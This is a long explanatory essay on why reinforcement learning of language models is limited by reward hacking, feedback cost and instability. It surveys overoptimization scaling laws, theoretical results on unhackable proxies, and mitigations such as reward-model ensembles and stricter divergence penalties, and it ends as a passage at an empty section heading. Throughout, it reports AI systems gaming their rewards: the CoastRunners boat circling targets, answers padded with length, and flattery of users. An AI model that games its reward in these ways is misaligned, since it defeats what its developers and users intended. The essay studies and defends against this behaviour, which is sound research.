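# Reward hacking, the cost of feedback and training stability as limits on reinforcement learning for language models

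## What is being constrained, and what does "binding" mean?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, apply RL late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a vast collection of documents and, usually, to imitate a smaller set of good answers. RL then shifts the model towards answers that people prefer or that pass a test. The gains can be large. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists DeepSeek-V3 at 39.2 percent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, and its RL-trained counterpart DeepSeek-R1-Zero at 71.0 percent.

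Surveys of reinforcement learning (RL) for language models repeatedly list the same obstacles to further progress: models learn to exploit the score, good feedback is expensive to collect, and training becomes unstable when developers push it hard. But an obstacle can exist without limiting what RL achieves. Judging whether it does requires some knowledge of how the training works and a definition of "limiting" strict enough to test.

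### From a score to a changed model

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software samples one according to these probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the response. In RL, the model is called a policy, which is a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs, written $\pi(y \mid x)$ for an output $y$ and a prompt $x$.

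Training repeats a short loop. The policy generates rollouts, each of them one complete attempt at a task. A verifier, meaning any procedure that scores outputs during training, gives each rollout a number, the reward. An update then changes the model's parameters so that the tokens of high-scoring rollouts become more probable and those of low-scoring rollouts less so. In its simplest form the update follows the gradient

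$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,(R - b)\Big]$$

where $a_t$ is the token chosen at step $t$, $s_t$ is the text before it, $R$ is the reward for the rollout and $b$ is a baseline, for instance the average reward. Suppose a model attempts an equation four times and solves it once, for rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25, so the correct attempt counts with weight 0.75 and each failure with weight −0.25. All tokens in the correct attempt share the credit, including any that contributed nothing. Had all four attempts failed, every weight would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that prompt.

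Reinforcement learning requires a person or program that can recognise a good answer, but nobody has to write one out. Any mistakes in judging the answers directly affect the training.

### Where the reward comes from

No formula exists for the quality of a summary or a piece of advice, so developers ask people to compare two outputs for the same prompt and choose the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual pipeline, called RLHF. Developers train a model that can follow users' questions, collect preference data and fit a reward model to it, and then optimize the language model against the reward model's ratings. The reward model makes this affordable because it can rate millions of rollouts without a person reading them.

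To turn comparisons into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of output $y$, the probability that a person prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

An output has a 50 percent probability of being preferred when the two scores are equal, 73 percent when it leads by one point and 88 percent when it leads by two. Fitting the reward model means choosing $r$ to make people's actual judgments as probable as possible. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula by assuming that a rater perceives each output's true value plus some random noise, and picks the output with the higher perceived value. Raters also make mistakes when the choice is obvious, so Christiano,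 Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, assumed that a rater answers at random 10 percent of the time.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. A more serious limitation is that the comparisons cover only a tiny part of what a model could write, and the reward model extrapolates everywhere else.

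The other source of reward is an automatic check. A program can run the model's code against unit tests (small programs that compare actual with expected results), match a final answer against a known one, or verify a formal proof. These are usually called verifiable rewards, and Liu and colleagues describe them as a driving force behind recent improvements in reasoning. An automatic check needs no rater, but it covers only what its author thought to check, and code can pass an incomplete set of tests without doing what the user wanted.

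Both sources therefore supply a proxy reward, which is the score that training maximizes as a stand-in for what people want. In experiments, researchers judge the proxy against a better measure, called the gold reward, which they treat as the truth.

### What training maximizes

The standard objective has two terms:

$$\max_\pi \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

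The first term is the expected proxy reward of the outputs that the policy writes, and it pulls the policy towards whatever scores well. The second term is a penalty for drift. Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, the model as it stood before RL, and the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from it:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

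The divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as the trained policy concentrates on outputs that the reference policy rarely produces. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty for each nat.

Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, explain that the penalty on drift from the reference model keeps the policy from degenerating into gibberish that exploits flaws in the reward function. The penalty also discourages drift that would have been an improvement, which is a reason to keep it small. Where an automatic check supplies the reward, Srivastava and Aggarwal count the reference model as optional.

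How much protection $\beta$ gives is clear from the exact solution, which Zeng and colleagues also state:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If two outputs were equally likely before training and their scores differ by two points, the higher-scoring one ends up about 7 times as likely as the other with $\beta = 1$, and about 485 million times as likely with $\beta = 0.1$. If the reward model was wrong about the two-point difference, the policy trained with $\beta = 0.1$ gives the wrongly favored output nearly all of the probability the two share.

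Nobody can sum over all possible texts, so algorithms approach this solution indirectly. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability to limit how far a single update moves the policy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) generates several rollouts per prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline, whereas PPO trains a separate model to estimate one. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) rearranges the exact solution above to fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without a reward model or rollouts.

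### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high proxy reward without achieving the intended goal. The standard example predates language models. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the course.

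The algorithm had worked as designed. The score is a fair proxy for racing well when people play, because they try to race, but it stopped being one when an optimizer pursued the score alone. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) relates such cases to Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a metric stops being a good one when people use it as a target. Its example is a cleaning robot whose designer rewards it for using bleach, because bleach use and cleanliness normally go together. The robot then pours the bleach down the drain. Past some point, further increases in the proxy reward can lower the gold reward. This is called overoptimization, and researchers have measured how it develops in language models.

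OpenAI also suggested that a very small amount of human evaluation might have stopped the boat from circling. If so, the hack resulted partly from a shortage of feedback, which is one reason these obstacles are hard to rank separately.

### When a constraint binds

Economists describe a decision as maximizing some result subject to constraints. A constraint binds if relaxing it slightly, with all else fixed, would improve the best achievable result. If $V(b)$ is the best achievable result when the limit is $b$, the derivative $dV/db$ is the constraint's shadow price, the gain from one more unit. The shadow price is positive when the constraint binds and zero when it is slack, however much the resource costs.

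So a large cost need not be a binding constraint. A laboratory might spend ten million dollars a year on comparisons even though its reward model stopped improving halfway through the purchase, in which case more comparisons would add nothing. A small cost can also accompany a binding constraint. If only one cryptographer can grade a laboratory's hardest tasks, and she has ten hours a week to spare, her fee may be trivial, but nothing else the laboratory buys will help on those tasks until it finds a second grader. A large bill does matter indirectly, because money saved on comparisons could buy computing time. In that case the budget is the binding constraint, and saving the same amount on rent would help just as much.

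Relaxing the constraint from reward hacking means training in the same way against a proxy closer to the gold reward. For the cost of feedback, it means getting more or better comparisons for the same money. For instability, it means using a method that lets a run go on longer, or take larger steps, without collapsing. Relaxing one constraint may immediately make another binding, so any claim about which one binds holds only for a given model, task and budget.

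Three tests follow from the definition. The most direct is to relax the constraint, change nothing else, and measure whether results improve, which estimates the shadow price itself. Such experiments are affordable mainly on small models, and they often use a gold reward that is itself a model, so the estimate may not carry over to the largest systems.

Another test is whether developers pay to relax the constraint. A firm should not pay more for a remedy than it expects to gain, so its spending indicates the least it believes the remedy is worth. That belief can be wrong, and where no remedy is for sale, a lack of spending is not evidence that the constraint is slack.

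The last test is whether the constraint makes work stop, as when a developer abandons a run or withholds a model. A constraint that stops work is clearly binding, but developers may have several reasons for stopping and announce only one. The test also misses constraints that slow every project in a laboratory without stopping any.

### How the list of obstacles took shape

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues listed five research problems about accidents in machine learning and sorted them by origin. The list included reward hacking and the cost of feedback, which they called scalable oversight, but not unstable training. Reward hacking arises from a wrong objective, while scalable oversight becomes a problem when the designer has a correct objective that is too expensive to evaluate frequently. They also saw that the second problem can lead to the first. A designer who cannot carefully inspect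 every office a robot cleans falls back on an easily measured signal, such as visible dirt on the floor, which is easier to game.

The paper did not estimate how severe reward hacking was. It said that work on the problem had been mostly theoretical, and that in the simple systems of the day such problems might not occur or might be correctable without much harm. It made the testable prediction that hacking would become more common as agents and environments grew more complex.

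A year later Christiano and colleagues quantified the feedback problem. RL agents of the time needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far too much for a person to watch. The researchers asked people to compare video clips one to two seconds long, fitted a reward model to the answers while the agent trained, and needed feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions. They also trained agents on the true reward, which amounts to unlimited perfect feedback and makes the study an early case of the relaxation test. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward, so more feedback could have improved the results only a little. On the video games Breakout and Space Invaders, agents trained on the learned reward never matched those trained on the true reward, even when a simulated judge made the comparisons without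 errors, so something about learning from comparisons still limited them.

A footnote in the same paper estimates that one Atari run took about 25 dollars of computing and about 36 dollars of labour for 5,000 labels, at the US minimum wage. Even free labels would have cut the total cost by only about 60 percent, and the researchers concluded that further reductions in the number of labels were already bringing diminishing returns. This may not hold for language models, whose answers take longer to judge than a two-second clip.

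Reward hacking and instability also occurred in these experiments. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same volleys endlessly. Training tended to be less stable on a learned reward than on the true reward, although average performance was comparable.

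As RLHF spread to chatbots, surveys routinely listed these obstacles. *AI Alignment* (2023) cites the high cost of frequent human evaluation as a reason for research on scalable oversight, a term it takes from Amodei and colleagues. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) separated tractable problems, which better technique could solve within RLHF, from fundamental ones, which require another approach. That distinction is useful, but it doesn't determine which problems bind. A fundamental problem can go years without binding because other limits hold models back, and those limits can include tractable problems that nobody has solved yet.

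In their 2025 survey, revised in 2026, Srivastava and Aggarwal name reward hacking, computational costs and scalable feedback collection as persistent challenges. In their chapter on limitations they add instability, meaning that models may forget earlier abilities or collapse into poor text. The chapter gives figures only for computing. They estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 126 gigabytes of memory for ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, about 280 for PPO with a reward model and about 140 for GRPO, not counting the memory for intermediate results. They cite experiments in which models hacked their rewards, but give no hack rate, the share of attempts in which a model exploits the verifier. They also describe human feedback as expensive without giving a price, and report that training sometimes collapses without saying how often.

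In one of the survey's comparisons, Google's model Gemma 2 27B had the highest score, a 57.5 percent win rate with another language model as the judge. Srivastava and Aggarwal think PPO probably taught the model to exploit the judge's stylistic preferences, which would be reward hacking. They may be right, but they offer no experiment that would distinguish this from Gemma writing better answers.

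Liu and colleagues say that how to scale RL efficiently without destabilizing a model is "still not fully resolved". *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) makes the strongest claim that reward hacking persists. It says that hacking has survived across model generations and that each fix tends to bring new gaming along some dimension nobody was monitoring. Its examples include flattering the user and padding answers. Persistence here means only that the rate of hacking never fell to zero, so hacking could be getting worse every year or could have become a minor problem.

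The tutorial by Zeng and colleagues, dated October 2026, ends with much the same list: extensive human annotation, heavy computation, careful tuning of settings, and reward hacking, which "remains a significant problem". It gives no figures for any of these. Its own experiments rank training methods by benchmark score, and one table records something close to a collapse. SPIN, which trains a model to favour example answers over its own earlier outputs, raised a small model's conversation score from 5.37 to 6.16 out of 10 in its first round, but the score fell to 3.29 after the second. SPIN uses no separate reward model and is not RL in the sense above, so we can infer little from this result about how often RL runs fail.

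## Why does optimizing an imperfect reward stop helping?

A proxy reward can score most outputs accurately and still mislead an optimizer. Optimization favours the outputs with the highest proxy scores, and the proxy overrates a larger share of these than of outputs in general.

### How selection picks out errors

The effect is easiest to see if we write the proxy score of an answer as its gold score plus an error. Suppose, in an invented case, that gold scores and errors both vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1 and have nothing to do with each other. A developer generates a great many answers and looks at those with a proxy score of 2. Such an answer might be excellent and accurately scored, or it might be an average answer that the proxy overrates by two points. Both are unlikely. Typically the answer is about one point better than average, and the proxy overrates it by about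 one point. For normally distributed scores with a mean of zero, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule:

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid G + E = s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

where $G$ is the gold score, $E$ the error and $s$ the proxy score. The noisier the proxy, the more of each apparent gain is error. But the expected gold score still rises whenever the proxy score does, in this case by half a point per point. Random errors of this kind make optimization wasteful without ever making it harmful.

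The harm comes from errors in the reward model that grow as the policy moves away from familiar outputs. Gao and colleagues use answer length as an illustration. If the longer answer was usually the better one in the human comparisons, the reward model learns to favor length. RL then makes longer answers more probable, and at first their quality improves too. Eventually the policy writes answers longer than any in the comparison data. The extra length no longer helps the reader, but the reward model has no examples to correct it and keeps scoring longer answers higher. From then on, the policy can earn more proxy reward by padding. The researchers had seen this in other experiments, where optimized policies wrote very long answers to prompts that called for short ones.

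Optimization helps at first because the reward model is fairly accurate close to the reference policy, and there are real improvements to find. It later hurts because, as the policy uses these up and moves toward outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on, more of the remaining proxy reward comes from the reward model's errors.

### The experiment with a fixed gold reward

Measuring the effect with human raters would take an enormous number of judgments, because every point on a curve needs a precise estimate of what people prefer. Gao and colleagues instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI project on instruction-following, and treated its scores as the truth. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. The researchers held back a tenth for testing and used the rest to train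 proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which they did not use in the optimization.

They used two methods of optimization. One was RL with PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers to a prompt and a program returns the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n leaves the policy itself unchanged, but the answers that come out are no longer typical of it. Their distance from the reference policy has an exact formula:

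$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The expression above follows from the ranking alone. If $u$ is the fraction of the policy's answers that score below the winner, its density is $n u^{n-1}$, and the expression is the average of the logarithm of that density. It equals 1.4 nats when choosing from 10 answers and 5.9 nats when choosing from 1,000.

KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against its square root, $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. They set the gold reward of the starting policy to zero and found that these formulas fitted the results:

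$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The coefficient $a$ reflects how much early optimization helps, and $b$ reflects how quickly that benefit shrinks as optimization continues. Both depend on the optimization method and the reward model. Gao and colleagues think that random error lowers $a$, while $b$ mostly reflects the reward model's failures on unfamiliar outputs.

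An invented example shows what the best-of-n formula implies. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the gold reward develops as follows:

| Answers per prompt ($n$) | KL (nats) | $d$ | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| about 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| about 200 billion | 25 | 5.00 | 0 |

The peak lies at $d = a/2b$, which is 2.5, and its height is $a^2/4b$, which is 1.25. At $d = 5$ the answers are no better than those of the starting policy, but best-of-n would need 200 billion answers to a prompt to get that far, and it would run out of computing time long before then. There is also little reason to go near the peak, since 100 answers achieve 94 percent of the possible improvement, as do slightly more than 60,000.

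RL has no such limit, because each update starts from the policy the last one produced. Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. According to the RL formula, the gold reward peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and falls back to zero at 2.7 times that distance. RL also used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement or damage, so KL is a poor way to compare the two methods. They look more alike when gold reward is plotted against the proxy score, and RL's gold reward reached a higher peak.

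Many formulas can produce a hump, so a good fit alone is weak evidence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the gold reward up to $n = 60{,}000$, which is stronger evidence. The RL formula has less support. It implies an infinitely steep improvement at the start, which can't be right, but they kept it because the alternatives extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter.

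Larger reward models gave better results. The coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's size, and the RL results could be fit by lowering $b$ while keeping $a$ fixed. With $a = 1$ again, lowering $b$ from one half to one third moves the RL peak from $d = 2.7$ to $d = 7.4$ and raises it from 1.4 to 2.5. With the same policy and number of comparisons, a proxy closer to the gold reward improved the best achievable result, so errors in the reward model were a binding constraint in this setup. More comparisons also raised the gold reward once there were more than about 2,000.

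A larger policy did not exploit the reward model any faster. The policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold reward and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, however. Gao and colleagues also warn that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for policies that can.

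### How good is the gold reward?

No person judged the answers behind these curves, so the curves may not hold for human judgment. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. Their experiment captures the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not the gap between the gold model and what people want.

One of their own examples shows the second gap. They asked the policy what is full of holes but still holds water. With 10 answers to choose from, the proxy selected "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it selected a muddled answer about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it selected an answer about potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Results for single prompts are noisy, but anyone who knows the riddle would rank the sponge above the potholes.

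This could bias the curves in either direction. The proxy and the gold model come from the same family and may share errors. If they do, exploiting a shared error raises both scores, and the experiment understates the damage. But heavily optimized answers may also differ as much from the gold model's training data as from the proxy's, so part of the measured decline could come from errors in the gold model's scores.

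The synthetic labels were also unrealistically consistent. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) report in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that human annotators typically agree with one another only 60 to 75 percent of the time. When they repeated the experiment with openly available models and deliberately reversed a quarter of the labels, optimizing against a single reward model still led to overoptimization. They also cite several studies with human raters that contain anecdotal evidence of it. This makes it fairly credible that quality as judged by humans also rises and then falls, but Gao's coefficients are not a reliable guide to how far a real system can be optimized before its quality peaks.

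### The same curve without a reward model

DPO fits the policy directly to a fixed set of comparisons, so it should avoid the problem if the only cause is querying a reward model on unfamiliar outputs. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which have different loss functions. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, with seven strengths of the KL constraint. In place of the gold reward, they used a win rate, which is how often GPT-4 judged a model's summary better than the one in the dataset.

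With all three methods, loosening the constraint improved the summaries up to a point and then made them worse. Under loose constraints, most models peaked only a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no overoptimization under IPO. The judge, GPT-4, was again a model rather than a person, but it had not supplied the training labels, so the result does not depend on training a proxy on the judge's own labels.

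Gao's RL formula fitted the win rates well, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in KL. However, a quadratic curve in $d$, the same form as Gao's best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. These results therefore confirm that win rates rise and then fall, but they don't show which formula is right.

The explanation is that a comparison constrains only the two answers in it. Under DPO, the policy implies a reward, equal to $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and training fits this reward to the comparisons. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, which the reference policy finds equally likely, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. The loss is lowest when A and B have equal probability. A policy that gives each of them 50 percent achieves this, but so does one that gives each 0.1 percent and puts the remaining 99.8 percent on C, which nobody has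 judged. Rafailov and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial task with a single comparison, and all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

Excessive length was one symptom, but a version of DPO that penalized length still overoptimized. Developers also could not detect the decline from the training statistics, because within each model size, the implied reward's accuracy on comparisons had no visible relation to summary quality.

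### Can a proxy be imperfect and still safe?

Since no proxy is perfect, a designer might settle for one that leaves things out but never favors a worse policy over a better one. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, provided the robot either cleans a room or leaves it.

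Even that proxy fails if the robot may act at random. Suppose one robot has a 60 percent chance of cleaning the attic and does nothing else, while another always cleans only the kitchen. Under the proxy, the attic robot earns 0.6 points on average and the kitchen robot earns none. But the owner gets more value from the kitchen robot, a full point compared with an average of 0.6 from the attic robot.

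Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the robot can choose any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards ranks them all equal. This is because expected reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. Unless two linear functions increase in exactly the same direction, there is some direction in which one rises and the other falls. Useful unhackable proxies do exist for a finite list of policies, but training can change a language model's probabilities by arbitrarily small amounts, so this exception is of little help.

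Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this standard is very strict. A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks a single pair of policies in the wrong order, even if training would never lead from one to the other. The theorem rules out a guarantee against hacking, but it does not show how often hacking occurs or how bad it is.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a definition closer to practice. It requires only that the proxy correlate with the true reward on the situations and actions that a base policy produces. Hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward below that of the base policy. In the paper's traffic simulation, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes as long as the automated cars drive like people. When the researchers trained the cars to maximize average speed, the correlation broke down and commutes became worse than before.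 By this definition, the decline in the table above is not yet hacking, since the gold reward stays above zero at any number of answers that a developer could realistically generate. Stopping at the peak would still give a higher gold reward.

### When a KL penalty is no protection

The usual safeguard is a KL penalty. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it made the policy stop earlier but did not improve the gold reward at a given KL distance from the initial policy, although they suspect this depends on the training settings. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail entirely, depending on how common very large errors in the reward are.

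A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential function. Suppose the reference policy produces outputs with an error above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, so errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion outputs. A policy that produces them once in a thousand outputs gains at least one point of proxy reward on average, with a KL divergence of only about 0.013 nats. Producing errors above a million once in a million outputs would give the same gain with a divergence of about 0.00003 nats. A policy can therefore reach any proxy reward while staying almost identical to the reference policy by this measure, without its answers getting any better. If the errors are instead normally distributed with standard deviation 1, an average gain of one point from error requires a divergence of at least half a nat, and larger gains require disproportionately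 more.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of sequences and searching for others with extreme scores. Most of the evidence suggested that the reward distributions had light tails. If a model gave the highest-scoring sequence they found as 1 percent of its answers, its average reward would rise by less than 0.03, while its KL divergence from the original model would increase by over 13 nats. They could not search all possible texts, so rarer and larger errors may exist.

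Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. If both conditions held, Gao's curves would not turn down, but they do. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are not independent of quality. Suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly but makes large errors in both directions on middling ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores go to middling answers that were overrated, so even very strong selection picks those over very good answers. Length bias creates a similar dependence, because extra length earns undeserved points and also makes the answer worse. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors, unlike the open ones.

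### The argument from information

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to communicate to make a proxy safe for an extremely capable agent. They consider an agent that knows its environment and fully maximizes a fixed proxy defined on outcomes. An outcome is catastrophic in their sense if it falls below a threshold between two baselines. The upper baseline is what an untrained, ignorant policy achieves, which is useless but mostly harmless. The lower one is what a capable agent achieves by maximizing an arbitrary reward. In simplified notation, the information that a safe proxy must contain about the true reward is at least

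$$I \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(v \,\|\, \epsilon\big)$$

where $v$ is the safety threshold, $\epsilon$ is slightly above the lower baseline and the divergence compares two coins that come up heads with these probabilities. The quantity $p$ is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, for whichever outcome is easiest. A small $p$ makes the requirement large because the designer cannot just name one safe outcome, which may turn out to be impossible. The proxy has to rank enough alternatives correctly that a safe one is always available.

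If we invent values of $v = 0.5$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $p$ = one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits. A comparison conveys at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons, about 25 times as many as Gao and colleagues used for training. If $p$ is one in a billion, the designer would need at least 2.3 billion comparisons.

The proof's weak point is its assumption that the value of one outcome carries no information about the value of any other. Reward models are useful because they generalize from the answers people judged to similar ones. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of similar outcomes with the same value. They argue that the bound remains just as large if an agent can attain either every outcome in a group or none of them. This is a strong condition, because an agent may be unable to produce one particular sequence of log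 entries but easily produce some sequence in which the software works. When a group is easier to reach than its individual members, less information is required, but Marklund and colleagues don't estimate how much less.

More encouragingly, the same paper proves that, under a mild condition, some proxy and some strength of optimization will beat the untrained baseline, however little information the designer can convey. Gao's curves show this pattern in practice, with the gold reward rising under moderate optimization of a flawed proxy and falling under too much. But the theorem does not identify the right strength, and finding it requires measuring the gold reward.

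### Ensembles of reward models

Some remedies try to detect where the reward model is uncertain. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. The models tend to give similar scores to familiar answers and different scores to unfamiliar ones. The researchers compared three ways to combine the scores: the average, the lowest, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. They used a 7-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences as the gold reward.

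For best-of-n, taking the lowest score or penalizing disagreement eliminated overoptimization up to 12,500 answers per prompt. All three combinations improved the final gold reward, by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Averaging still led to overoptimization with noisy labels, because one member that badly overrates an answer can raise the average.

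In RL, the two cautious combinations reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it on their own. Adding a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01) eliminated the rest without noticeably hurting performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which held back performance considerably. The ensemble thus let the policy move further before its performance began to fall, and larger reward models added to this benefit.

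An ensemble can only detect errors that its members do not share. If the data favour length, models that start from the same pretrained network and learn from the same comparisons will probably all overrate long answers, and then even the lowest of the five scores is too high. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues state their conclusion in the title of a 2023 paper, *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking*. Coste and colleagues did remove the decline, but their results are compatible with this conclusion because they used small models, tested a limited range and measured the outcome with another model.

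Ensembles also take more compute to run, because each reward model must score every rollout. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a version that needs less, a single network with three separate output layers. In its experiments, gold reward under standard PPO rose and then fell, as usual, and the single network achieved about the same gold reward as three full reward models. This may mean that the separate models were not very diverse to begin with.

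### Stricter penalties and fresh comparisons

Laidlaw and colleagues change the penalty instead of the reward model. KL divergence depends on the logarithm of how much more probable an output has become, which is why rare and extreme errors are so cheap to exploit. The chi-squared divergence depends on the ratio itself:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1$$

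The policy that raised the frequency of extreme errors from one in a billion to one in a thousand has a KL divergence of 0.013 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 1,000. For comparison, shifting a normal distribution by one standard deviation gives a chi-squared divergence of 1.7. Limiting chi-squared divergence therefore limits how much a policy can gain from errors, as long as their variance is finite.

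Laidlaw and colleagues penalize changes in the situations a policy reaches as well as in its actions, because small changes in behaviour can add up to a very different outcome. They prove that the proxy reward minus a suitable penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. The weaker the correlation between proxy and true reward, the larger the penalty must be. In tests on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and RLHF, their method prevented hacking better than the usual penalty on actions. But the penalty also limits how much the policy can improve, because it keeps the policy close to its starting point. Using the theorem to set the penalty also requires an estimate of the correlation, and therefore some judgments of true quality.

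The remaining option is to update the reward model as the policy changes. Marklund and colleagues name continual learning of human preferences as a candidate solution for this reason, and Gao and colleagues estimate how much it could help. If a developer divides a run of total distance $d$ into $k$ equal parts and trains a new reward model on new comparisons before each part, the final gold reward is $b\,d \log k$ higher than in a single run, provided the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up. With invented values of $a = 1$, $b = 0.5$ and $d = 8$, a single run ends at −0.3, slightly worse than where it started, while the same run split into two parts ends at +2.5. Gao and colleagues did not test the formula, and it cannot hold for very many short rounds. Each round would also need new comparisons of the current policy's outputs, so this remedy increases the amount of feedback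 needed.

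## How much does each further comparison buy?

More comparisons make the reward model more accurate, so the policy can move further from the reference policy before errors outweigh real improvements (overoptimization). Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean formula for its effect. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose a formula in which the achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

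### Two ceilings on the gain

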